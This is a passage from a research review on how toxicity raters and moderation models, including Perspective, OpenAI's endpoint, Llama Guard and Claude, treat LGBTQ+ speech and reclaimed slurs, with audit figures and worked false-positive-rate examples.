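On average, the LGBTQ and control pools of raters differed very little. The odds that an LGBTQ rater would call a comment more toxic were about 4% higher than for a control rater. Screening may have narrowed the difference, since raters had to score at least 75% on a test with set answers. But on 12.5% of comments, the two pools' average ratings were at least one point apart on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with 49% of those on which the averages matched.

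The large differences between LGBTQ and control raters went in both directions. Every LGBTQ rater and no control rater found it toxic to call homosexuality a deviation from normal behaviour. Four of the five control raters and no LGBTQ rater found "I feel the same fear for the gay members of my family" toxic. Only the second kind of disagreement affects how often supportive speech is wrongly flagged, and an average over thousands of comments can hide it.

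These ratings also affect the models trained on them. Goyal and colleagues trained a separate small language model on each pool's ratings. One comment supported LGBT people and rejected the idea that gay marriage is a sin. The control pool's model scored it 0.52 and the LGBTQ pool's model scored it 0.12, so with a threshold of 0.5, only the control pool's model would flag it.

Later studies disagree on which group is stricter. *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), a survey of 17,280 people, found that LGBTQ+ raters had 1.64 times the odds of calling a comment toxic. But *ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) found that out-group raters judged posts about LGBTQ+ people more toxic than in-group raters did. The material may explain the difference. *ModelCitizens* used posts from ToxiGen, whose machine-written statements all concern a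 particular group, and asked whether each post would be toxic to that group. The survey's raters judged more general comments.

Suvarna and colleagues also tested whose labels make the best training data. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on labels from different raters and scored each version against in-group judgments. Accuracy was 75.2% with in-group labels, 74.9% with a majority vote of both groups and 72.3% with out-group labels. The test set had 669 posts, so the version trained on in-group labels got about two more posts right than the version trained on the majority vote.

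Other characteristics can matter more than whether a rater is LGBTQ+. In *Hope vs. Hate* (2025), 375 people, 98 of them LGBTQ+, rated comments on LGBTQ+ news. LGBTQ+ and other raters agreed with each other (Cohen's kappa of 0.449) about as much as all raters did (0.431 on Fleiss' kappa, a version for larger groups), while Republicans differed more noticeably from Democrats and independents. *Accurate and Data-Efficient Toxicity Prediction when Annotators Disagree* (2024) found that a model could predict individuals' ratings well from their survey answers and past ratings, without their demographics. In *Who and What?* (2026), only two rater characteristics predicted toxicity ratings in all three data splits: whether the rater was happy to see the item and whether they wanted it removed. These explain little because both are so close to the toxicity rating itself.

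These studies suggest that a rater's identity generally predicts their judgments poorly but can matter a great deal for particular comments about their own group. They also give little reason to expect members of that group to agree with one another. In *ModelCitizens*, Krippendorff's alpha for posts about LGBTQ+ people was 0.30, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

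### The IYKYK study

Reclaimed slurs are a harder test. For *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of the targeted communities to judge 300 posts, 100 each for the f-word, the n-word and the b-word. They started with about 12,000 posts from X and added examples from existing datasets. They then selected posts that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic or not toxic, leaving out those with middling scores. Chance and Chang later reused the 300 posts in their audit of guard models.

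Six people labelled the f-word posts, six the n-word posts and nine the b-word posts. They decided whether the slur was derogatory, whom it was aimed at and in what context the author used it. They also labelled each use as "pride" (reclaiming the word to express dignity in belonging to the group), "insular" (reclaiming it as a sign of camaraderie) or neither. Finally, they said whether they would want a moderation model to report the post as hate speech if the author belonged to the group, and whether they would if the author did not.

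| Slur | Would report, in-group author | Would report, out-group author | Alpha, in-group author | Alpha, out-group author |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f-word | 29% | 56% | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| b-word | 41% | 56% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| n-word | 24% | 54% | 0.17 | −0.06 |

The percentages are shares of all judgments, and they show how much it matters who wrote a post. For the f-word, the same annotators wanted to report the same posts nearly twice as often when they imagined an outsider writing them. But telling annotators who the author was did not make them agree. Agreement was lower still on what kind of reclamation an f-word post contained, with an alpha of 0.07, and highest on whether the use was derogatory, at 0.27.

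Seven annotators gave interviews, and three of them discussed the f-word. One trans interviewee did not reclaim the word and saw it as belonging more to cisgender gay men. The study counted all LGBTQIA+ people as the in-group, but for this person the word was out-group language. Another said harm depended on derogatory intent and could come from "any word really". A third wondered whether removing a post to spare one person was worth the harm to people who use the word for themselves.

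Some disagreements had simpler causes. Two people gave opposite labels to a tweet about women wanting "a lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Several posts containing the f-word were about cigarettes, which people in Britain and Australia call by a short form of the word.

The sample was small and unrepresentative, as the researchers acknowledge. They recruited through Queer in AI, Black in AI and Women in ML, so the annotators knew more than most people about AI and content moderation. Of 54 people who filled in the first survey, 21 finished the task. The annotators received definitions but no training, and the researchers did not control for whether English was their first language. Six people from this background are enough to show that members of the LGBTQ+ community disagree about the f-word, but not to show how LGBTQ+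 people in general judge it.

### How the annotators compared with Perspective

Chance and colleagues also compared the annotators with Perspective API's identity attack score, which is meant to detect hateful comments that target someone because of their identity. Perspective's documentation, quoted in a discussion on GitHub, describes its scores as probabilities, so a toxicity score of 0.8 means that eight out of ten people would perceive the comment as toxic. The researchers therefore compared each post's score with the share of annotators who would report it. If three of the six annotators would report a post that Perspective scored at 0.8, the gap is 0.3. They averaged the sizes of these gaps, ignoring whether Perspective's score was higher or lower than the annotators' share.

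| Slur | Average gap, in-group author | Average gap, out-group author |
|---|---|---|
| f-word | 0.31 | 0.30 |
| n-word | 0.42 | 0.14 |
| b-word | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| All three | 0.30 | 0.22 |

Chance and colleagues conclude from the overall figures that Perspective's scores fit the assumption that the author is from the out-group, but this result depends on the n-word. Without it, the average gap between Perspective's scores and the annotators' is about 0.25 for in-group authors and 0.26 for out-group authors. For the f-word, Perspective matched the annotators about equally badly under either assumption.

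The averages don't distinguish scores that were too high from scores that were too low, so they don't show that Perspective was too strict. It scored a joke about smoking twenty cigarettes far too high, but it gave about 0.07 to a sexual remark containing the f-word that every annotator would have reported if an outsider had written it.

Part of the gap comes from the small number of annotators. Suppose 30% of the community would report each post and Perspective scored every one at 0.3. In groups of six, the share who would report a post would still differ from that score by 0.15 on average, because sometimes nobody in the group would report it and sometimes three or four people would. The comparison also treats perceiving an identity attack and wanting software to report hate speech as the same judgment, but someone might recognise an attack and still not want software to act on it.

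### What low agreement means

Chance and colleagues argue that labels from in-group members are not enough to create a reliable standard for reclaimed language. Their results do make it implausible that every post has one correct label. It is less clear how many posts are disputed, because alpha summarises all of them in a single number:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance

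When annotators imagined an in-group author, they wanted to report 29% of the f-word posts. Two people who each reported 29% of posts at random would disagree on 41% of all posts. Alpha was 0.17, which means that pairs of annotators disagreed on about 34%. With an out-group author, alpha was higher, at 0.24, even though pairs disagreed slightly more often, on about 37% of posts. This is because the answers were more evenly divided, so more disagreement was expected by chance.

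An auditor needs to know how many posts were unanimous, but an alpha of 0.17 is compatible with very different counts. If every disputed post had split the annotators three to three, about 43 of the 100 posts would have been unanimous. If nearly every post had a single dissenter, there might have been none.

An auditor who wanted only undisputed examples of reclaimed slurs would probably find very few in this collection. All the annotators chose the same type for only 3% to 7% of posts, and in almost all of those cases they agreed that the slur was not reclaimed. Treating pride and insular uses as one category raised full agreement to between 11% and 13%.

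In HateXplain, another dataset, raters agreed unanimously on about half the posts. Muhumuza and colleagues trained small language models that got about 80% of those posts right, compared with 58% of the disputed ones. An auditor can therefore score a model on clear cases, but should not assume that it does equally well on the rest.

*Human and LLM Biases in Hate Speech Annotations* (2024) found that, for some combinations of raters and targets, people often disagreed but were no more likely to overestimate hate than to underestimate it. Labelling mistakes that are balanced in this way can still distort a comparison between groups.

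The worked example in the previous section had 1,000 acceptable and 400 abusive comments on LGBTQ+ topics, and 9,000 acceptable and 800 abusive comments on other topics. Suppose a fair model wrongly flags 5% of acceptable comments and catches 80% of abusive ones in both groups, but careless raters mislabel a random 10% of comments of each kind. The LGBTQ+ comments labelled acceptable will then include 40 abusive ones. The model will correctly flag 32 of these, but an auditor will count them as wrongful flags. The measured FPR will be 8.2% for LGBTQ+ topics and 5.7% for the others, although the true rate is 5% for both. The error is larger for LGBTQ+ topics because a higher proportion of the comments on them are abusive, so abusive comments make up a larger share of those labelled acceptable.

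### How a disputed label changes the false positive rate

Real disagreement among labelers causes a different problem, because there may be no true rate to estimate. Suppose three people label 100 posts containing a reclaimed slur, and a model flags some of the posts.

| Raters who would flag the post | Posts | Flagged by the model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 4 |
| One | 30 | 15 |
| Two | 15 | 12 |
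| All three | 15 | 15 |

The model's FPR depends on how many of the three raters must object for a post to count as abusive, even though the model's decisions stay the same. Under a majority vote, the 70 posts in the first two rows are acceptable, and the model flags 19 of them, an FPR of 27%. If one objection is enough, only 40 posts are acceptable and the FPR is 10%. If all three raters must object, 85 posts are acceptable and the FPR is 36%.

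The IYKYK results show a similar effect with real labels. Chance and colleagues measured the distance between Perspective and the annotators under two voting rules, with 0 meaning that they match. For f-word posts by assumed in-group authors, the distance was 0.28 if one annotator's objection was enough and 0.69 if a majority had to object.

Alternatively, an auditor can report results for each level of agreement among raters. In the example, the model flags 10% of the posts to which nobody objected, 50% of those with one objection and 80% of those with two. Readers can then see where the model is strict and apply their own standard. An auditor who needs a single figure can count each rater's vote separately. Raters in the example cast 195 votes for "acceptable", and 54 of these (28%) were on posts that the model flagged. But a platform still has to keep or remove each post. Gordon and colleagues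 point out that even a model that perfectly predicted the split among raters could make decisions that many people would reject.

Another option is to score only the posts on which all raters agree. This gives an FPR of 10% in the example, and a wrongful flag is hard to dismiss when no rater objected to the post. But it excludes 45 of the 100 posts, including many that a real platform would find difficult to judge, so a low FPR on the rest would be weak evidence that the model handles reclaimed slurs well in general. Auditors using this method should report how many posts they excluded and how often the model flagged them.

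Auditors can also score the model separately for each assumed author. Suppose the raters would accept 80 of the 100 posts if the author were in-group but only 45 if the author were out-group. If the model flags 28 of the 80 and 9 of the 45, its false positive rate is 35% for in-group authors and 20% for out-group authors. A majority vote that ignores authorship would combine the two cases, so in-group authors, who have the most reason to use the word, could not see their own risk.

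It is hard for a platform to know who wrote a post. Chance and colleagues oppose predicting people's identities to improve moderation, because it would support surveillance. Asking more LGBTQ+ people to label posts also has a drawback. Participants in *Queering the Audits* warned that the work exposes queer annotators to concentrated hatred of people like themselves. Muhumuza and colleagues recommend that it be voluntary and properly paid, with mental-health support.

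## Do models flag posts that only mention or support LGBTQ+ people?

Moderation models wrongly flag some posts that only mention or support LGBTQ+ people, but how often depends heavily on the model and the kind of text. The usual explanation is that a model trained on examples of abuse learns which words tend to occur in it. People use "gay" in many insults but in few comments about unrelated topics such as football or recipes, so the model starts to treat the word itself as evidence of abuse.

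### How an identity term becomes a sign of abuse

Suppose a training set contains 10,000 abusive comments and 90,000 acceptable ones, and "gay" appears in 400 of the abusive comments and 600 of the acceptable ones. Only 10% of all the comments are abusive, but 40% of those containing "gay" are. A classifier that raises its abuse score whenever the word appears will make better predictions on this data, so training reinforces this. The other words in a long comment may outweigh the effect, but a comment like "I'm gay" has hardly any other words.

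Real datasets can be even more lopsided. For one test, *Lost in Moderation* used 552 HateXplain sentences containing LGBTQ+ terms such as "lesbian" and "trans". Raters had labelled 76% of the sentences as hate speech, although the terms themselves were neutral.

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2018) measured this problem in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* by putting different identity terms into the same short phrases, producing about 77,000 template sentences, half of them toxic. To reduce the bias, they added harmless examples containing the over-flagged terms to the training data. In the example above, adding another 3,125 acceptable comments containing "gay" would bring the share of abuse to 9.7% both among comments with the word and in the whole set, so the word alone would not help the classifier predict abuse. However, developers have to know which words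 to balance, and any term they overlook will stay associated with abuse.

Three years later, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) published *HateCheck*, a set of functional tests for hate speech detectors. Each test covers one skill, such as recognising negation or counter-speech. According to the summary in *Lost in Moderation*, the academic models they tested were biased against several groups. Perspective did better, sometimes over-flagging particular groups but showing no systematic bias against any of them. Its main difficulties were with counter-speech, negation and reclaimed slurs. This suggests that plain mentions of a group were becoming one of the easier cases for models to classify.

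### An audit of five moderation services

The audit by Proebsting and colleagues had less reassuring results. They tested Perspective, Google Cloud's text moderation, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Llama Guard, and Anthropic's Claude with a moderation prompt that Anthropic publishes for developers. Under that prompt, Claude is supposed to block hate speech, explicit sexual content and harmful misinformation, among other things, and allow most other content. The version of Llama Guard was apparently older than Llama Guard 3, since its prompt listed six categories of unsafe content instead of fourteen.

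The researchers ran seven datasets through each service. Four contain a total of 543,859 short texts: news-site comments, tweets, posts from a white supremacist forum, and the template sentences from Dixon and colleagues. The other three contain 23,722 longer texts: OpenAI's moderation test set, film plots, and summaries of television episodes. For films and television, they used age ratings as labels. A service had no good reason to flag the plot summary of a film rated PG-13 or lower.

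Each text could belong to any of nine identity groups: men, women, Christian, non-Christian, straight, LGBT, white, non-white and disability. Human coders had already tagged the news comments by group. For tweets and forum posts, the researchers searched for words from lists of neutral terms, slang and slurs. For films, they relied mainly on Wikipedia's categories. On news comments, the word lists agreed with the human tags 99% of the time for LGBT content.

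The template sentences are the clearest test of whether the word itself matters, because only that word changes. The table gives speech suppression scores, which compare a group's false positive rate, or its median score, with that of the whole dataset.

| Service | LGBT | Straight | Calculated from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 3.60 | 2.28 | Median scores |
| OpenAI | 2.26 | 2.55 | Median scores |
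| OpenAI | 3.59 | 1.83 | Flags |
| Google Cloud | 1.16 | 0.93 | Median scores |
| Llama Guard | 0.89 | 0.41 | Flags |
| Claude with Anthropic's prompt | 0.70 | 0.63 | Flags |

Perspective's 3.60 doesn't necessarily contradict HateCheck, because it is a ratio of medians, and both medians could be far below any threshold a newspaper would use.

OpenAI had trained its model on similar template sentences, and the flag-based score was 0.0 for six of the nine groups and 0.1 for non-Christian religions. Only the LGBT and straight groups still had high scores. The training seems to have worked for race, religion, gender and disability but not for sexual orientation.

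### What the ratios leave out

OpenAI wrongly flagged far fewer LGBT template sentences than Llama Guard did, despite its higher score (3.59 versus 0.89). OpenAI's score is based on 79 wrongful flags among roughly 7,570 acceptable LGBT sentences, or about 1%. Llama Guard's score is below parity because it flagged sentences about other groups even more often.

Proebsting and colleagues published enough counts to estimate false positive rates for the three services that return flags. Their results for short texts combine the templates with real comments, and separating the two changes the results considerably.

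| Service | Templates, LGBT | Templates, all | Real posts, LGBT | News comments, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1% | 0.3% | 50% | 22% |
| Llama Guard | 25% | 28% | 32% | 19% |
| Claude with Anthropic's prompt | 4% | 6% | 50% | 32% |

The real LGBT posts are nearly all news comments, so the last two columns are roughly comparable. All three services wrongly flagged real LGBT posts more often than comments in general: about 2.3 times as often for OpenAI, 1.7 times for Llama Guard and 1.5 times for Claude.

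The published pooled scores for short texts are lower, at 1.35 for OpenAI, 1.42 for Llama Guard and 0.92 for Claude. Template sentences make up 55% of the LGBT texts in this pool but only about 14% of all the texts. Claude rarely flagged templates, so they sharply lower its flag rate for LGBT texts but hardly change its overall rate. Its score therefore doesn't necessarily mean that it treated LGBT speech slightly better than average.

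These rates are estimates from rounded figures, and one of the published figures appears to be wrong. The paper gives Claude's overall false positive rate on short texts as 0.6. Multiplied by Claude's score of 1.97 for text about white people, that rate would mean Claude flagged 118% of the acceptable text about them. The overall rate calculated from the counts is about 0.31.

The researchers also ran regressions on acceptable text to separate each identity tag's effect from the effects of the other tags and text length. An LGBT tag multiplied the odds of a wrongful flag by about 1.7 for OpenAI and 2.0 for Llama Guard. It raised Perspective's score by 0.14 on a 0-to-1 scale and slightly lowered Google's. For Claude, the effect was close to zero and not statistically significant. The regression distinguished templates from real short texts only by length, so this null result may have the same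 cause as the pooled score of 0.92.

Overall, content about some other groups was affected more than LGBT content. A non-Christian tag multiplied the odds of a wrongful flag by about 3.1 for OpenAI, 3.8 for Claude and 5.4 for Llama Guard, and also raised the scores from Perspective and Google. Short texts about white people also had high false positive rates, with a score of 2.33 for Llama Guard. These groups come up in arguments about immigration, terrorism and race, and the arguments as well as the groups seem to have triggered the flags and higher scores. The researchers read 50 short texts that OpenAI had wrongly flagged and classed 42 as political.

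Film and television summaries caused fewer problems. OpenAI wrongly flagged about 5% of acceptable LGBT summaries and other longer texts, Llama Guard 6% and Claude 11%. OpenAI's score for this material was higher for straight content (1.98) than for LGBT content (1.64), so the plots it wrongly flagged may simply have had more romance or sex. Proebsting and colleagues acknowledge that stories about different groups also differ in other ways, and that identity itself may not explain the gap.

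### Why LGBT speech is flagged as sexual

The categories that some services report give some idea of why they flag a text. Proebsting and colleagues compared the categories used by OpenAI, Llama Guard and Google. Across these services, acceptable text about disability was more likely than other text to be classified as self-harm, text about non-Christian religions as hate, and LGBT text as sexual content.

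Flagging gay content as sexual fits an old stereotype of gay people, but the services over-flagged straight content as sexual too. They may therefore treat any mention of sexual orientation as sexual, perhaps because words like "bisexual" and "heterosexual" are common in pornography and sex advice. This could also explain why OpenAI's template training failed for these two groups. The artificial sentences OpenAI describes taught the model about hateful content, which would do little to weaken an association with sex.

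A model that penalised LGBT and straight identity words equally would still affect LGBTQ+ people more, because straight people seldom need to say that they are straight. A gay man who mentions his orientation may just be explaining who his husband is. In the news comments, coders tagged 12,063 as LGBT and 1,428 as straight, so an equal penalty would affect about eight times as many LGBT comments.

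Such flags can also break the model's own rules. The Llama Guard prompt in this audit explicitly allows discussion of sexuality and sex education, and Chance and Chang note that the hate policy for Google's ShieldGemma permits positive references to a protected group. Neither set of rules, as written, gives a platform a reason to remove a coming-out post.

### Which words raise the score?

*Lost in Moderation* looked more closely at individual words. Between March and August 2024, the study sent about five million queries to Perspective, OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Google's text moderation and Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator. The OpenAI model was text-moderation-001, which dates from March 2023.

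They first measured how well each service separated hateful from acceptable text about eight groups. The table gives the AUC for LGBTQ+ content; an AUC of 50% is no better than chance. To make groups comparable, they drew half of each test sample from the group and half from the whole dataset.

| Service | News comments | HateXplain | ToxiGen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 85% | 90% | 69% |
| Google | 60% | 83% | 57% |
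| Microsoft | 60% | 75% | 49% |
| OpenAI | 72% | 95% | 86% |
| Perspective | 86% | 89% | 73% |

On news comments, Amazon, OpenAI and Perspective had their lowest AUC of the eight groups on LGBTQ+ content. On HateXplain, Amazon, Google and OpenAI had their highest AUC of the groups tested on LGBTQ+ content. How well the services judge LGBTQ+ content compared with content about other groups therefore depends on the dataset, and an audit that used only one of these datasets could have found them either worse or better at it. The news comments about LGBTQ+ people average 70 words and often contain an argument, while HateXplain's posts are short and explicit.

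AUC does not show whether a service is too strict or too lenient, so the researchers also swapped identity terms in template sentences such as "Being gay is great" and in real posts from HateXplain. Bias was stronger for LGBTQ+ terms than for any other group's terms, and it appeared in every service and both datasets. OpenAI's endpoint was the least biased overall.

On average, sentences with "gay" scored 0.24 higher than their counterparts with the dominant term, while sentences with "LGBTQ+" scored only 0.05 higher. With a gap of 0.24, a comment that scores 0.50 with "straight" would score 0.74 with "gay" and exceed a threshold of 0.7. The two terms probably differ because people use "gay" as an insult but rarely use "LGBTQ+" that way. A company that tests its model only on sentences about "the LGBTQ+ community" could therefore miss most of this bias.

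The gaps were usually smaller in hateful sentences. These already score close to the maximum, so an identity term can raise the score only slightly. The bias therefore mostly affects text that would otherwise pass moderation.

For their third experiment, the researchers used SHAP to find out which words had caused the wrongful flags. SHAP hides different combinations of words in a sentence, records how the score changes and gives each word a share of the total change. All five services had an LGBTQ+ term among the five most influential words in wrongly flagged sentences: "gay" for OpenAI on ToxiGen and for Google, Microsoft and Perspective on HateXplain, and "homosexuality" for Amazon on ToxiGen. The most influential words also included ones like "kill", "porn" and "loser".

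Two of the researchers then read 928 wrongly flagged texts about all kinds of groups and coded the reason for each error. Neutral mentions of a marginalised group made up 27% of the codes for Microsoft, 20% for Amazon, 18% for Google and 15% for OpenAI, but only 6% for Perspective. Counter-speech made up 6% to 9% for every service. Perspective's low share of neutral mentions agrees with HateCheck's finding that Perspective handled them better than most models. Proebsting and colleagues also found Perspective the most even-handed service overall, and suggest this is because Jigsaw has long focused on the problem.

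### Were the flagged posts really acceptable?

Both audits contain evidence that some of the labels were wrong. Proebsting and colleagues read a sample of 50 wrongly flagged or high-scoring short texts from each service and found bias against a named group in 23 of the texts for OpenAI, 18 for Llama Guard, 12 for Perspective, 9 for Claude and 1 for Google. Biased speech does not always break a moderation policy, but some of these flags were surely defensible. If OpenAI's sample is typical, nearly half of its supposed errors on short texts are disputable.

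*Lost in Moderation* gives a lower estimate. Its coders judged texts labelled "acceptable" to be hate speech in 13% of their codes for Perspective, 10% for OpenAI and no more than 3% for the other three services. They were "unsure" in another 9% to 17%. The estimate may be lower partly because the researchers had tried to keep only texts on which at least three annotators agreed.

OpenAI and Claude wrongly flagged an estimated half of acceptable LGBT comments, but an LGBT tag in that data means only that a comment mentions LGBT people. The comment might support them or attack them in terms that most raters did not consider toxic. A model could flag many polite arguments against gay marriage and few comments in favour of it, and still have a false positive rate of 50%. People discussing LGBTQ+ topics under news articles therefore ran a high risk of a wrongful flag, but the rate does not measure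 how much of that risk fell on LGBTQ+ people and their supporters.

Template sentences avoid most of this uncertainty, since nobody would dispute that "Being gay is great" is acceptable. But people rarely write like that, and some of the templates, such as "hug gay", are not even sentences. They also average only five words, so the identity term has more influence than it would in a normal comment. A model may flag a strange fragment that no user would post or, like OpenAI's, pass almost every harmless template but wrongly flag many real comments.

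The templates and word swaps show that identity terms raise scores in several services. On real comments about LGBTQ+ topics, the services made many more mistakes than the templates alone would suggest, but those comments don't show how many of the mistakes were caused by identity terms.

### Sentences that praise LGBTQ+ people

Researchers can write supportive sentences to test models with, which is easier than finding them in existing datasets. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, generated more than 1.3 million sentences about 125 groups. Most were hateful, but 318,750 were positive, such as "All [group] are great people" and "Some [group] enhance our community", and another 60,000 were neutral. The list of groups included gay, transgender and LGBTQ+ people, along with several slurs for each kind of target.

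They tested OpenAI's omni-moderation endpoint, Mistral's moderation endpoint, Perspective, and four general models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3. They used a short prompt to have the general models rate the text for hate speech from 1 to 10 and decide whether to flag it. When they tried ten versions of the prompt on 1,000 sentences, each model gave nearly the same answers (Krippendorff's alpha above 0.9), so the differences between models are unlikely to come from the wording of the prompt.

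Most systems gave simple statements of support low hate scores. The average score for positive sentences without slurs was below 0.02 in five of the seven systems and about 0.1 in the other two, Perspective and Mistral's endpoint. Even 0.1 is well below a normal threshold. OpenAI's endpoint, for instance, appeared to flag text at a score of 0.40.

None of the groups that the paper highlights for high scores are LGBTQ+. Mistral's endpoint gave scores above 0.99 to praise of white nationalists and Ku Klux Klan members, and averaged more than 0.1 for praise of blind people and Republicans. Perspective scored praise of "stupid people" 0.60 on average. Both systems seem to have relied more on the group's name than on what the sentence said about the group.

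An average over about ninety terms can be low even if three of them score high. If sentences about gay, transgender and LGBTQ+ people had all averaged 0.5 and the rest zero, the overall average would still have been below 0.02. The results show that systems such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek V3 rarely flagged praise in general, but are weaker evidence about praise for LGBTQ+ people.

Slurs made a large difference to the scores. Averaged across all the models, positive sentences with homophobic slurs scored 0.519, compared with 0.526 for antisemitic slurs and 0.616 for the most severe anti-Black slur. The same praise for "commies" scored below 0.035. Individual models disagreed sharply. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored the sentences with anti-Black slurs from 0.855 to 0.998, treating the slur as hateful whatever the sentence said. OpenAI's endpoint gave more weight to the praise and scored them from 0.018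 to 0.142.

Fasching and Lelkes class these sentences as implicit hate speech, so they consider a high score correct. That is reasonable for "All [slur] are great people", which sounds like a backhanded compliment from an outsider. But a model that reacts to the slur regardless of context would presumably also flag a post in which a gay man used it affectionately about his friends. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o had thresholds close to zero for one of the homophobic slurs, so they flagged nearly every hateful test sentence containing it, even those they gave a low hate score.

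The same study found that hateful sentences about sexual orientation had the highest average score of any category, 0.822. Slurs probably raised that average, because the category seems to consist of eight terms, five of them slurs. The high score therefore may not mean that the systems protect gay people especially well.

### Guard models and newer audits

All of these tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so it is unclear whether newer models have the same problem. Even recent audits can test older models. Chance and Chang published theirs in November 2026, but the general models they tested included GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2. Old models can also remain in use for a long time. OpenAI was still publishing documentation for its September 2024 moderation model in 2026.

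Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) audited a slightly more recent set of guard models in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*. They ran sentences from Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages, through Llama Guard 3, MD-Judge and Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. They also applied four filters that developers use to remove harmful text before training a model, one of which is a simple list of sexual words.

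| System | Flagged, cisgender mentions | Flagged, transgender mentions | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 21.5% | 38.1% | 1.8 |
| MD-Judge | 33.0% | 48.1% | 1.5 |
| Qwen3Guard | 43.6% | 68.3% | 1.6 |
| List of sexual words | 48.5% | 76.8% | 1.6 |

These are shares of all the sentences, including any that deserved a flag, so they are not false positive rates. They are also much higher than they would be for ordinary web text, because the comparison covers only sentences that at least one of the four filters flagged. If web mentions of transgender people appear more often in pornography, some of the gap could come from correct moderation.

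MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard agreed moderately well with the word list, which cannot consider context (Cohen's kappa of about 0.5), while Llama Guard 3 agreed less, at 0.25. The agreement suggests that sexual vocabulary strongly influenced the first two models. Proebsting and colleagues similarly found that services over-flagged LGBT text as sexual. A different filter, based on racist and misogynist slurs, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones because its list contained no trans-related terms.

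Two linguistics students then read 500 of the sentences and decided whether they would remove each one. They would have kept 91.3% of those that the guard models flagged, including one that called a young lesbian and a drag queen the "most compelling characters". The 91.3% figure strongly suggests that many of the flags were excessive, but it is not an estimate for web text as a whole, because Stranisci and colleagues chose many of the sentences for the systems' disagreement on them, and such sentences are likely to include more mistakes. The students were also deciding whether to remove text from a training set, and someone might keep a sentence there that they would not want under a teenager's video.

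All three guard models flagged transgender mentions more often, even though they had different developers and different lists of harms, so a quirk in one company's product is an unlikely explanation. These results don't show whether the latest general models do the same, and a model that interprets whole sentences should be less likely to rely on a single word. Auditors could test this by running the same word swaps and real comments through a current model and publishing its false positive rate for each group.

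## Can models tell reclaimed slurs and queer slang from abuse?

No model tested on reclaimed slurs reliably separates them from abuse, and one guard model flagged every reclaimed use in its test set. Slurs are harder to judge than a word like "gay", which is neutral but often appears in abuse. A slur is hostile in its ordinary sense, so a model can recognize a reclaimed use only from the rest of the post or from information about the author.

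### Reclaimed slurs and joking insults

A slur names a group and also expresses an attitude towards it, often disgust or hatred, as Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues explain in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024). A reclaimed slur still names the group but expresses a different attitude. The "pride" and "insular" labels in the IYKYK study come from the philosopher Robin Jeshion, who treats a reclaimed slur as a word with more than one meaning. The hostile meaning survives alongside the new one, so a platform can't solve the problem by removing reclaimed words from its list of slurs.

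Slurs also differ in how far they have been reclaimed. Many people now use "queer" as a neutral label. The d-word is still taboo, though marches that carry it in their name are partly an effort to reclaim it. Chance and colleagues describe how casual homophobia made the f-word seem acceptable in mainstream entertainment in the early 2000s, until advocacy and greater queer visibility led people to reconsider it in the mid-2010s. If a model is trained on two decades of web text, its training data therefore probably includes the f-word as abuse, as a throwaway joke and as a term of affection.

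Joking insults don't need to contain slurs. One example is "reading", a drag queen practice that *Reading Is What?* (Passa, 2023) describes as putting someone down with witty and creative language. For example, a queen might say, "That wig has survived three wars and lost all of them." Linguists call this mock impoliteness, because people who know the practice don't take it as an attack. McKinnon's *The use of ‘reading’ as an interactional practice of mock impoliteness*, a study of drag queens' backstage talk, found that performers valued these insults as a way of "building a thick skin" for a hostile world. A model given only the sentence about the wig has little evidence that it is friendly.

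### Early evidence from Perspective

For *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?*, Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes (2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent American drag queens. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than white nationalists' accounts. When the researchers read the tweets, they found cases where conventionally offensive words meant something different in LGBTQ speech and Perspective had not accounted for it.

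The comparison doesn't give a false positive rate, because the drag queens' higher scores reflect two problems. Perspective misread some friendly posts as hostile, and its definition of toxicity covers rudeness, which is a poor measure of hate. A white nationalist can argue for an ethnically pure state without swearing. Both problems would have affected a platform that used the scores to find hateful accounts.

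In *Non-Binary Gender Expression in Online Interactions* (2023), Dorn and other colleagues compared eight groups of Twitter users, defined by the pronouns in their bios. Tweets by people with non-binary pronouns got higher toxicity scores than those by people with binary pronouns, even though they contained less profanity. In USC Viterbi's *Flagged for Being Queer* (2024), Dorn said that the less represented a gender group was, the higher its tweets scored.

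This study also measured scores, not errors, so it cannot show how many of the tweets deserved a high score. Its users came from a single collection of tweets about COVID-19, and it left out non-binary people who did not list their pronouns. The higher scores could come from reclaimed slurs, identity terms or the subjects these users discussed.

### The same sentences from different authors

Dorn and colleagues then built a dataset, QueerReclaimLex, to isolate the effect of reclaimed slurs. They started with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people with non-binary pronouns in their bios. They picked tweets that Detoxify had scored as highly toxic but whose use of a slur might not be derogatory. Replacing the slur with a blank produced 109 templates, such as "intergenerational [slur] friendships are soooo important".

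They filled each blank with eight words in turn: "queer", "femboy", "sissy", "transvestite", the f-word, the d-word, the t-word (a slur for trans people) and another slur for trans women. This gave 872 sentences. Six gender-queer annotators, recruited through Queer in AI, judged the sentences, with two assigned to each. Each annotator decided whether the sentence would be harmful if its author belonged to the group the slur targets, and whether it would be if the author did not.

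The annotators judged 15.5% of the sentences harmful when the author was in-group and 82.4% when the author was out-group. Part of this gap came from the instructions, which listed eleven ways a post could be harmful. Two of them, causing reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system, applied to all authors. The other nine, including using a slur pejoratively and stereotyping a minority, applied only to out-group authors. An annotator who followed the instructions strictly would rarely have marked an in-group post as harmful.

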